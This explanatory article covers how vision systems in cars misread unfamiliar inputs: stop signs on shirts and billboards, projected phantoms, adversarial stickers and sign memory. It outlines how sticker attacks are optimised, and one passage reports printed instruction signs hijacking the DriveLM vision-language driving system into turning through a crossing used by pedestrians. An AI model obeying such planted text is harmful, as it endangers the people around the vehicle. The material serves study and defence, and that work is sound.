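# Failures of vision systems on unfamiliar inputs, from stop signs on shirts to faces in objects

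## How vision systems recognise things, and what makes an input unfamiliar

In 2024, Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, stood by the road in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped for him, according to a Carscoops report based on his videos. Most human drivers would have recognised the sign as a picture on a shirt and driven on.

A vision system is software that takes in camera images and returns a description of what is in them, such as a dog, a lorry or a face. Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Most have instead learned from labelled examples since about 2012, when the field's deep-learning period began according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026). These systems tend to do well on images that resemble their examples, but other images can lead them to make errors that seem absurd to people. Such errors have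 occurred in cars, photo apps and school security cameras.

News reports often fail to distinguish between several kinds of program that do different jobs. A classifier takes a whole image and picks a label for it from a fixed list of classes. An object detector draws boxes around things in the image and gives each box a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A face detector is an object detector for a single class. *Object Detection*, an encyclopedia entry by Amit, Felzenszwalb and Girshick, lists faces, along with people and cars, as the usual things to look for. A face detector finds where the faces are, and a face recogniser then identifies them by comparing each detected face with stored ones. A camera that focuses on the nearest face needs only the detector, but a police search for a suspect needs both. In that search, the detector can box a face that isn't there, or the recogniser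 can put the wrong name to a real face.

### From pixels to a labelled box

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image stacks three such grids, for red, green and blue. The first version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a well-known family of object detectors, took in images 448 pixels wide and 448 high, so it received a street scene as 602,112 numbers, none of which marks the boundary between a sign and the sky.

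The next step turns pixels into features. A neural network is a chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a convolutional network, the first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter gives a high value wherever the patch under it matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so their values can represent corners, patches of red with straight sides, or lettering. These patterns come from training rather than from engineers. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label a person supplied, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Training keeps patterns that lower the loss, whether or not a person would call them part of the object.

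The detector then produces candidate boxes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes how Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, does this. At every position on its feature grid, the detector places template boxes, commonly nine (three sizes in each of three shapes). For each template it computes an "objectness" score, which separates objects of any class from background, and a correction to the box's position and size. Where two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the one with the higher score. A few hundred boxes go on to the second stage, which gives each a class and adjusts its edges again.

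YOLO has no separate proposal stage. The original version divided the picture into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, so it always produced 98 boxes. For each box, it multiplied a box confidence, which should reflect both whether an object is present and how well the box fits it, by the probability of a class given that there is an object. A box confidence of 0.9 and a stop-sign probability of 0.8 give a detection score of 0.72. Skipping the proposal stage let YOLO process 45 images a second, fast enough for a moving robot, but made it somewhat less accurate on small objects.

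Either way, the detector outputs a list of objects, each with four numbers that define its box, a class from a set the engineers fixed beforehand, and a score. In a car, this list goes to other software that tracks the objects over time, predicts where they will move and plans what the car should do. The car can therefore respond badly to an object even when it has detected it correctly.

### Scores that must add up to 100%

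The class scores deserve a closer look, because people read more into them than they contain. Suppose a classifier has three classes, stop sign, speed-limit sign and advertisement, and its last layer gives an image the raw scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Most classifiers convert raw scores into percentages with a function called softmax:

p(class) = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

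The constant e is about 2.718. The three exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 9.41. Dividing each by the total gives 78.6% for stop sign, 17.5% for speed-limit sign and 3.9% for advertisement.

The first figure is the stop sign's share of a fixed total that covers only the three classes on the list, so it does not mean there is a 79% chance that the image shows a stop sign. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, not on how high or low they are. A photograph of a teapot might get raw scores of −5.0, −6.5 and −8.0, a poor match for every class. The classifier would still return 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%, because it has to divide 100% among its three classes and "teapot" is not one of them.

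*Object Recognition*, a textbook chapter from MIT, presents this as the designer's assumption that exactly one of the listed classes is in the picture. For images that can carry several labels, the chapter uses a different function, the sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. The first set of scores then becomes 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, which don't have to add up to 1, and the teapot gets three values below 0.01. This is a better result for the teapot, but it depends on the network having given it low raw scores, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

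Object detectors can also label a candidate box "background", which they need because most boxes contain road, wall or sky. If the first example included a background score of 4.0, background would get 85.3% of the total and the stop sign's share would drop to 11.5%. Newer transformer-based detectors, such as DETR, use a "no object" label for the same purpose.

This partly serves as the missing "none of the above", but the detector learns background from examples too. In training, a predicted box that overlaps no labelled object counts as background, and the training procedure pushes its class scores down. If nobody labelled mattresses, a mattress on the road in a training picture counts as background, just as bare tarmac does. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) concludes that detectors explicitly learn not to detect things outside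 their label list. A detector can therefore fail on an object of an unlisted class either by reporting it as a listed class or by missing it altogether. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on testing detectors with unknown objects, describes both failures.

### Thresholds and the errors they trade

Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system acts only on boxes that score above it and leaves the rest out of its output. Raising the threshold removes false positives (reports of things that aren't there) but adds false negatives (failures to report things that are), and lowering it does the reverse.

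In an invented example of this trade-off, a set of test photographs contains five real stop signs. The detector returns eight boxes labelled "stop sign", with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.82, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20. The first, second, fourth and sixth boxes contain real signs, and the other four are mistakes. The remaining real sign gets no box.

| Threshold | Boxes reported | False positives | Signs missed | Share of reports that are right | Share of signs found |
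|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 80% |

The best row depends on which errors matter more. A car maker worried about missed signs will prefer 0.50 to 0.92 and accept some needless braking. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 has no benefit here, because the fifth sign has no box and so can't be detected at any threshold.

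Researchers usually compress such a table into one number, average precision, which runs from 0 to 100%. Precision is the share of reports that are right. Plot it against the share of targets found, for every possible threshold, and average precision is the area under the curve. In the example it comes from going down the list of boxes and noting the precision each time a real sign turns up: 100%, 100%, 75% and 67%. The sign that never turns up counts as zero, and the average over all five is 68%. (Benchmarks differ a little in how they compute the area.)

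The test also needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual rule divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and typically accepts the box if the result is above 0.5. A box of the correct size that sits a third of its width too far left scores exactly 0.5, so the rule is fairly lenient about position.

Average precision is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it describes a deployed detector poorly because it combines results across all thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses only one. It also ignores how serious each error is. Nor does a box's score necessarily equal its chance of being right; boxes that score 0.9 might be right six times in ten. *FindMeIfYouCan* notes that researchers usually set the threshold where it gives the best average precision on test images from the familiar range. That is a sensible compromise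 for those images, but it gives no reason to expect the threshold to suit others.

### The familiar range, and four ways out of it

A vision system's training distribution is the range of images it learned from, together with how often each sort occurs. An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if its kind appears rarely or never in that range. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that the images a system meets later come from the same distribution as the training images. A university lecture, FAU's *Domain shifts, Ethics, and Bias* (2025), questions how realistic this is, using the example of a classifier that learns from pictures taken with a professional camera. The assumption fails if the classifier is then given dim, tilted phone snapshots, even if they show the same objects.

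The choices people make when building a dataset shape the training distribution. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019), in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, describe assembling 52,453 fully labelled street images with 313 classes of sign. They set quotas by continent, such as 20% for North America and 10% for Africa. They gave priority to images that already seemed to contain a sign, so signs are more common in the collection than on an average stretch of road. Their annotators kept poor images in which a sign was still recognisable, but rejected pictures from unusual places or viewpoints and those too blurred or overexposed to be useful for training. These choices make sense for a dataset, but a vision system in a car still has to handle frames overexposed by the sun.

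Inputs can be unfamiliar for different reasons. The simplest is that the scene is rare, such as a horse on a motorway or a lorry on its side. The picture is sharp and nobody has tried to fool the system, but its training data contained few or no similar examples.

Glare, fog, or dirt on the lens can degrade the image of an ordinary scene. The object itself can also be marked or partly covered. *What happens when AI gets confused*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, lists stickers, overhanging branches and graffiti as everyday sights on road signs that can lead to a misreading.

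A depiction is a picture of a thing. Depictions cause trouble for vision systems when they appear where the real thing might, as with a cyclist pictured on the back of a van or a stop sign printed on a billboard or a shirt.

People design adversarial inputs to make a system fail. Usually a computer searches many candidates for the most damaging pattern, such as the arrangement of stickers that most lowers a detector's stop-sign score. A system that can recognise a sign partly hidden by a branch may therefore still miss one with these stickers on it. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, list unusual poses, natural corruptions and adversarial attacks as separate findings about where classifiers fail.

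The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. A vandal's sticker can look much like an attacker's. Carr's shirt fits better among the depictions than among the adversarial inputs. Although he wanted to fool the cars, he wore a copy of a standard sign and did not search for a pattern that would exploit Waymo's software.

A stop sign printed on a shirt also shows why "out of distribution" is an incomplete description until one says what is being compared with what. The pattern, a red octagon with four white letters, is very familiar, but its surroundings are odd because the sign is on cloth, at chest height, and moves with the wearer. A definition based on classes misses this. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) counts an object as out of distribution when its class lies outside the training classes, and "stop sign" is normally one of them. Other researchers draw the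 line between datasets instead of classes, and *Open-set object detection* (2024) argues that the question of what counts as unknown is often ill-posed. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of a stop sign on a motorway just after a sign that allows 120. The stop sign looks normal, and only the speed limit before it makes it implausible.

Even the surroundings of a stop sign on a shirt resemble those of a sign that drivers must obey, because road workers hold stop signs right next to their bodies. In a statement about another incident, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*, Waymo named a construction worker with a stop sign among the situations it prepares its cars for.

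Depictions don't always lie outside the training distribution. In Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs, 5.45% of the training boxes are marked "depiction", according to *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), including two busts marked as depictions of people. The Mapillary annotators used the label "dummy" for things that look like signs but aren't, such as car stickers and reflections. *Object Recognition* leaves open whether a toy car is a car, but someone has to settle the same question for a printed stop sign to determine where the error lies. If the annotators' rules count the print as a stop sign, a detector that boxes Carr's chest is correct, and any error lies in the later decision to stop, but if they count it as a dummy, the box is a false positive.

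## Stop signs on clothing and billboards

Whether Waymo's cars made a mistake with Jason Carr depends on how their software classified him. His videos can't show that directly, but they make some explanations more likely than others.

In the first video, Carr came out from behind some parked cars and revealed the shirt, and a Waymo Jaguar I-Pace stopped. Commenters replied that the car might have stopped for a man stepping into traffic. Carr tried again from the pavement, and according to Carscoops the car still stopped. At night the results were mixed, perhaps because the shirt reflects less light than a real sign. Jordan Mulach of the Australian site CarExpert reports that cars stopped in three of the four extra tests from the pavement, and that in the original test the car drove on once Carr walked away or hid the shirt.

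This is a better experiment than it looks. Moving to the pavement was a sensible answer to the objection, and hiding the shirt removes the sign while leaving the man in place. But there were very few trials. Three stops in four passes is compatible with a true stopping rate from about 19% to 99% (the exact 95% interval). The reports also don't describe a matching set of passes in a plain shirt. Even if Carr had made four of those and no car had stopped, the result would be only suggestive, because if the shirt made no difference, all three stops would still fall among the four shirt passes one time in 14. Viewers also saw only the passes that Carr chose to post.

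The car's logs would show whether the detector drew a "stop sign" box on his chest, but outsiders don't have them. Waymo did not immediately respond to Carscoops, and neither article includes an explanation from the company. Even so, the AI-generated summary of *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in the OECD's international incident database, states as fact that the system misinterpreted the shirt as a real traffic signal. The videos support only the weaker claim that the shirt probably contributed to the stops. The entry classes the event as a hazard because nobody was harmed.

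### A man with a sign, or a sign on a man

Carr guessed that the car had mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. The car's behaviour after stopping can partly test this, because each possible explanation implies different behaviour. If the car is waiting for a pedestrian, it should go once he clearly isn't about to cross, whatever he is wearing. If it is responding to an ordinary stop sign, it should stop, give way and drive on with the sign still in view. If it has mistaken him for a road worker, it should stay stopped while the sign is showing, because drivers have to wait until the worker lowers the sign or turns it round.

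In Mulach's account, the Waymo waited until Carr left or hid the shirt, which is how a car should treat a worker. This is weak support for Carr's explanation, because walking away removes a pedestrian as well as a sign, and neither article gives the length of the wait. Still, Carr's explanation seems the best supported of the three.

It also matches what Waymo has said it wants from its cars, which have to obey people as well as signs on poles. *Watch A Waymo Driverless Robotaxi Get Pulled Over By The Police* (Dnistran, 2023) describes a parade in Phoenix where a police officer directed a Waymo to pull over and let an oncoming vehicle pass. After that incident, Waymo made the statement FOX 10 Phoenix quoted about preparing its cars for a construction worker with a stop sign.

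If the software did treat Carr as a worker, its policy of stopping was probably right, but it misidentified him. A human driver would look for a reflective vest, cones or a closed lane before obeying him, and a car could use the same clues. When those clues are missing or unclear, a short needless stop on a quiet street is usually less harmful than failing to stop for a real worker. Waymo's cars have also made the opposite error. Fortune (2025) reports a software recall after Texas officials documented at least 19 cases of the cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

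The shirt also gives a prankster less new power than the headlines implied. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who has immobilised Waymo cars by pulling in front of them and setting out traffic cones, which the cars treat as marking a no-go zone. The cones are real, so a detector that reports them is correct. But the car has no way to determine whether the person who placed them had the authority to do so, and the same is true when it mistakes a shirt for a worker's sign.

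### The billboard that stopped a Tesla

On 14 April 2021 Andy Weedman, a Tesla owner, posted that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a picture of a stop sign on it. The car was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while the driver stays responsible. In a follow-up video, the car slows from 35 miles an hour to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*.

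The billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses and showed a stop sign beside an enormous police officer. The car braked repeatedly at the same spot, with no worker present and no obvious reason to stop except the picture. The picture is much more likely to be the cause than a wrong entry in the car's map, though a map error could also make the car brake there every time, and the evidence comes from one car in one place, without published logs. Stopping for Carr's shirt can be defended because a person displaying a stop sign might be directing traffic, but that defence doesn't apply to a billboard.

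The obvious remedy, training cars to disregard signs on billboards, could make them drive through real stop signs. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* points out that a real stop sign can stand in front of a billboard and, from the car's position, appear to be part of the advertisement.

Teslas have made related errors with things that aren't pictures of road signs. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) cites one car that stopped for a Burger King sign and another that slowed for the moon after classifying it as a yellow traffic light.

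### Signs made of light and lottery numbers

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and their collaborators had deliberately caused the same kind of error before Weedman's car encountered the billboard. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) summarises this work on advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). The researchers use the word "phantoms" for flat images, projected or shown on a screen, of things that a car would respond to.

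In one test, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it at 18 miles an hour. The car braked to 14 miles an hour. To measure how briefly a stop sign could appear and still register, the team put a white screen two metres in front of the car and played 24 videos at 24 frames a second. The sign appeared for one frame in each second of the first video, two frames in the next, and so on up to the full second. Signs that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames, registered every time. However, longer-lasting signs were shown fewer times, from 24 showings of the one-frame sign to one showing of the full-second sign, so each duration above ten frames was tested at most 14 times.

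In the best-known demonstration, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into nine consecutive frames, about half a second, of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube. They played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a hacked digital billboard. A Tesla on Autopilot drove up and stopped. In *Demo*, they report that it stopped because Autopilot identified the phantom sign. The television was itself an obstacle in the road, so a drive past it with the untouched advertisement would have been a useful check, but the paper doesn't describe one.

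Sources give different durations for the sign that stopped the Tesla. The project page's headline gives 125 milliseconds, *Demo* gives 500, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising an article in Wired, gives 420. The report gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye 630, a different product that the team also tested, so the headline probably uses the Mobileye's figure for the Tesla by mistake. All of these durations are short enough for a human driver to miss the sign, but it can still affect a car that remembers a sign after one brief detection.

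The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had no real pedestrian to detect, but the car braked for the projected one anyway. Nassi and colleagues think this probably reflects a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what the camera detects even when other sensors don't confirm it. They kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email between May and October, but they inferred the policy from outside, and Tesla's reasons aren't public. If they are right, the car braked both because its camera system detected a pedestrian who wasn't there and because its policy didn't require other sensors to confirm the detection.

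The Mobileye 630 PRO is a simpler product, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but can't steer or brake. In the 2022 experiments, Nassi and colleagues drove at about 25 kilometres an hour towards road signs cast by a portable projector. The device recognised signs in colours that no road authority uses, and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The team concludes that the device classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context. That goes a little beyond the evidence, which covers a handful of colours and one unlikely surface. Tolerating odd colours can also be useful, since real signs fade and street lamps tint them.

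The last test used a printed lottery advertisement with winning numbers in circles, which look rather like speed-limit signs. The researchers changed one number from 35 to 30, because the Mobileye device doesn't recognise a 35 limit, and stuck the advertisement on the back of a car. The device reported a 30 limit. It also reported a 50 limit, based on an unaltered number in the advertisement, so an ordinary lottery poster on a bus could cause the same error without any attack.

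### Why a picture passes for a sign

A good picture of a stop sign produces nearly the same pixels as a real one. If the training examples included few pictures of stop signs labeled as something else, the detector wasn't trained to use more than the octagon and its lettering. Nassi and colleagues likewise regard phantoms as a flaw in how detectors learn, rather than a bug that a programmer could patch. The problem also affects other classes of object, and the team shows a detector reporting the people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians.

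Size seems an easy way to tell the difference, but one image doesn't contain it. In a simple camera model, the width of an object in the image is

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a roadside stop sign 75 centimetres wide appears 30 pixels wide at 50 metres. A 30-centimetre print on a shirt appears the same width at 20 metres, and a three-metre sign on a billboard does at 200 metres. To calculate the real width, the car needs a separate measurement of distance from a source such as a second camera, its own movement between frames, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

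With a distance, size becomes useful, and so do several other clues. They work better for some cases than others:

| Clue | Roadside sign | Worker's sign | Sign on a shirt | Sign on a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real width | Standard | Often smaller | Smaller | Often much larger |
| Mounting | Its own pole | A hand or a short staff | A person's chest | Part of a larger panel |
| Movement | None | Moves with the worker | Moves with the wearer | None |
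| Stored map | Usually listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Junction nearby | Usually | Often not | Anywhere | Anywhere |

The billboard differs from a roadside sign on most of these clues, so a car that combined them should reject it. The shirt also differs from a roadside sign, but it resembles a sign held by a worker on nearly all of the clues. It is therefore harder to reject than the billboard, although both are pictures of the same sign. A rule strict enough to exclude the shirt by size, mounting or map position would also exclude many signs that workers hold up.

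Depth measurements expose a projected pedestrian immediately, because a real pedestrian has volume and a patch of light on tarmac has none. They help less with stop signs, because a real stop sign is also flat, but they can show whether a sign stands by itself or is part of a larger surface. Waymo (2021) gives this as a use for lidar, which can help its software work out that a stop sign is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus, so the company had considered depictions some years before Carr's videos. Lidar provides weaker evidence when a sign appears on someone's chest, because a worker may hold a real sign right against the body.

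Even a real metal stop sign doesn't always require a car to stop. In *Drago Anguelov (Waymo)*, a lecture at MIT, Anguelov illustrated rare situations with footage from one of Waymo's cars. According to the transcript on Transcript.lol, the footage shows a cyclist carrying a stop sign. Nobody has to stop for that sign, even if it is real. A car has to determine whether someone with the authority to do so put the sign there to direct this traffic, and the sign's appearance is only indirect evidence of that.

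Nassi's team tried to build some of these clues into a filter called GhostBusters, which checks a sign after a detector has found it. One small network examines the surroundings with the sign masked out. Three others examine the sign's brightness, its apparent depth as the car moves, and its surface, where leaves or bricks might show through. A final network combines the results of all four. On the team's test images, the filter caught 99.4% of the phantoms and rejected no real signs.

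Those images came from night drives past real signs and past projections on nine surfaces. A projection glows at night, unlike cotton or a paper poster, so the result may not apply to Carr's shirt or Weedman's billboard. The zero also calls for caution because of the size of the test set, which had 5,108 images. Even if every one had shown a real sign, zero wrong rejections would be compatible with an error rate of about one real sign in 1,700. That rate could matter for a filter designed to overrule stop sign detections.

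### Collecting the odd ones

Instead of adding a separate filter, engineers can train the detector on better examples. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* summarises a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described how the company did this for stop signs half hidden by leaves. The engineers had noticed that the boxes around such signs appeared in some frames and vanished in others. They trained a small model on the examples they already had to pick out partly hidden stop signs, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands, which the engineers used to retrain the main system.

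The method is clever because the first model doesn't need to be very good. It only has to find likely candidates among an enormous number of uninteresting frames. The same approach could presumably collect stop signs on billboards, labeled as pictures. Weedman expected more training to fix the problem in his car.

Karpathy's examples of awkward stop signs included ones that construction workers wave and ones that hang off school buses. A detector trained on many such images learns, as it must, that a stop sign can appear at chest height, in motion, far from any junction and without a pole. It then has few grounds left for rejecting a stop sign on a T-shirt. More data can therefore reduce missed signs but increase false detections, unless it includes enough examples of people with stop signs that drivers should ignore, and those are rare.

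Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, both senior figures at Mobileye, argue in *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) that adding data, computing power and model size is too slow a way to reach very low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They would separate the search for failures from the work of fixing them, and describe an in-house tool called Meteor for the search. They have a product to promote, but Karpathy's account gives their argument some support. His engineers could request examples of hidden stop signs from the fleet only because they had already noticed the flickering boxes.

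### Signs that newer models can read

Newer systems might cope better with depictions. Some experimental driving software uses vision-language models, which take in images and text together and can describe a whole scene in words. A model that can describe "a man in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it" has at least some of the information needed to avoid stopping for the printed sign.

The ability to read creates a different weakness. A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, printed signs with instructions such as "Proceed" and "Turn left" and showed them to DriveLM, a research system for driving. The attack on DriveLM succeeded 81.8% of the time, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the team used simulations and a miniature robotic car, and that the danger doesn't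 necessarily extend to driverless cars now on the road.

Unlike Carr, the team searched for signs that would work. A language model proposed and refined the wording, then a second stage adjusted the colour, size and position. Small changes mattered a good deal. "Proceed" in black on neon green failed, while a version in yellow and a darker green succeeded, and the researchers don't fully understand why. In the "Turn left" example, DriveLM had been braking to avoid a possible collision. With the sign in view, its decision was to turn through a crossing that people were using, and its stated reason was that it was following traffic signals or lane markings. The researchers found that such signs can override safety considerations even when the model still recognises the pedestrians.

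## Stop signs altered with stickers

The Santa Cruz team used a computer to search for signs that would mislead DriveLM. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues had applied the same idea in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) to a much simpler system, which could only label pictures of signs. They stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the system labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They modelled the stickers on graffiti, because people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it.

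### One pattern for many viewpoints

Most earlier attacks altered image files, often so faintly that a camera would not pick up the change from a print. The pattern on a road sign sticker has to be visible to a camera after printing, and it has to work from many distances and angles. As a car approaches, the sign grows in the image and the viewing angle changes, so a pattern that misleads a classifier from 5 feet away may fail from 40 feet.

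The search for such a pattern resembles training, except that it leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the picture, to lower the loss for a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. In outline, it looks for the pattern that minimises

λ × size of the change + average loss for the wrong label

The average covers many images of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, so a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. The full version also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce and confines the changes to the sign itself, because an attacker can't change the background.

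### The laboratory and the moving car

The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network that Eykholt's team built and trained to distinguish the 17 most common signs in an American collection. It labelled 91% of the collection's test images correctly.

For the laboratory test, the team photographed the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. When the stickers formed an abstract design, the classifier labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 photographs, the source of the 100% success rate in the paper's abstract. A second design, which looked like the words "love" and "hate", succeeded in ten of the 15. The classifier labelled the sign correctly every time when there were no stickers on it.

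Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Some of the successes were also narrow, and in the closest case the 45 mph label scored 0.37 and the stop sign label 0.31.

For the moving test, the team mounted a smartphone camera on a car and drove towards the sign along a straight track from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame of the video. The classifier labelled the sign with abstract stickers as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of these frames, and labelled the clean sign correctly in every frame tested. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, labelled an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

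*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) describes a successful repeat of the abstract sticker attack on the same trained network that the original attack targeted. The network misclassified every image and gave 95.6% of them the wrong label that the attack intended.

However, neither classifier came from a commercial car, and neither had to find the sign before classifying it, as a car would. People cropped each image around the sign by hand to match the images used in the search. When the team later cropped the images semi-randomly, LISA-CNN's rate of the intended error fell to 70%, though the classifier still mislabeled the sign 90% of the time. The team also had full access to the network's weights, which an attacker would not normally have for a commercial car. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker might reconstruct a close copy of the network,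 but they left attacks without such access as an open question.

Researchers disagreed at the time about how much this mattered for driving. Eykholt and colleagues cite a paper by Lu and others, *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*, which reports that altered signs failed against the object detectors of the day. Eykholt's team responded with an improved method that did mislead a detector, which answered that objection, although a detector is only one component of a car.

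### Four cars on a car-park roof

A broad test of commercial cars finally came in 2025, when Wang, Xie and colleagues presented *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at NDSS, a computer security conference. They tested hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign. Appearing attacks do the opposite, making a system report a sign that isn't there.

The team chose three published methods for making stickers, including a later version of Eykholt's. By its count, only these three had hidden real signs from systems whose internal workings the attacker did not know. The team had no access to the car makers' software either, so it designed the stickers to mislead two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

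The four car models came from leading brands in the United States. By the team's estimate, the setup represents at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. On sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park, the researchers drove the cars at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. If the car displayed the correct sign, the attack had failed. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, with three runs of each. (Three methods and two research detectors give six designs for each sign, so 30 combinations would fit five sign-reading functions across the four cars, presumably because some of the cars read only one of the two signs.)

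The attack failed in 28 combinations. It succeeded every time in the other two, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car model. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

The two averages measure slightly different things. The original papers mostly counted errors by research models, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches in which a car failed to display the sign. The lower figure is the better guide to how these stickers affect cars, because it comes from tests on cars.

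The 6.67% average is also a poor guide to any single car, because all six successes came from two designs that beat one function six times out of six. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems, even in cars from top brands, can be more vulnerable to these attacks than research models are. They also found that an earlier success against a commercial car, reported in the paper that introduced one of the three methods, did not generalise to the cars they tested.

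Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 71% for that combination. The 28 failures together make a high general rate very unlikely, although they are not independent, because the same designs and cars recur among them. The weather was always good. The stickers had been designed for other detectors, and an attacker who obtained a car's own software might do better.

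A successful attack also does not show that a car would drive through a stop sign. The researchers recorded what the car displayed, and a human driver can still see the sign when its symbol is missing from the dashboard.

### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason for the low success rate is that a car can keep treating a sign as present after it disappears from view. In a demonstration, they showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it. The car still treated the sign as present 60 seconds later.

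They call this spatial memorization. The car stores a sign's type and position until it no longer needs to respond to the sign, for example because it has passed it. Three of the four models did this. This helps in ordinary driving, because a sign can disappear behind a lorry or leave the camera's view before the car reaches it. It would also help with the flickering boxes that Karpathy's engineers noticed around half-hidden stop signs.

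Memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. To create a false sign, an attack only has to work once. If an attack has the same chance p of working at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, then

chance of hiding the sign = pⁿ

chance of a false sign appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

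With ten moments, the results are as follows.

| Chance of success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A research paper that reported only the first column would give no hint of the difference between the other two.

The same arithmetic changes the meaning of Eykholt's 84.8%. His team expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack that works in 84.8% of frames would win such a vote easily. Suppose instead that the car remembers a stop sign after one correct frame, and that the classifier labels the remaining 15.2% of frames correctly. Over ten independent frames, the stickers would then hide the sign only 19% of the time. (They might still put a false 45 mph limit into the car's memory alongside the stop sign.)

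These figures depend heavily on the assumption that moments are independent. Successive frames show the same stickers in the same light, so an attack that has just worked will probably work again. In the extreme case, a sticker might work throughout half of all approaches and at no point in the other half. Hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed 50% of the time. Real approaches presumably fall between this case and the table. But however dependent the moments are, an appearing attack can't be harder than a hiding attack with the same success rate at each moment, because an attack that works at every moment also works at one of them.

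Wang and colleagues use a metric that doesn't require the same success rate all the way along the road. They measure the rate at different distances and divide the approach into segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment in which a detection could put the sign in memory, and an appearing attack has to succeed in at least one. If the success rates in the m segments are s₁ to sₘ, and the segments are independent, this gives

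hiding = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₘ)

In the simplest example, an attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, so the usual average is 50%. For the whole system, however, a hiding attack with these rates succeeds 0% of the time and an appearing attack 100%. This example doesn't need the independence assumption because each rate is either zero or one.

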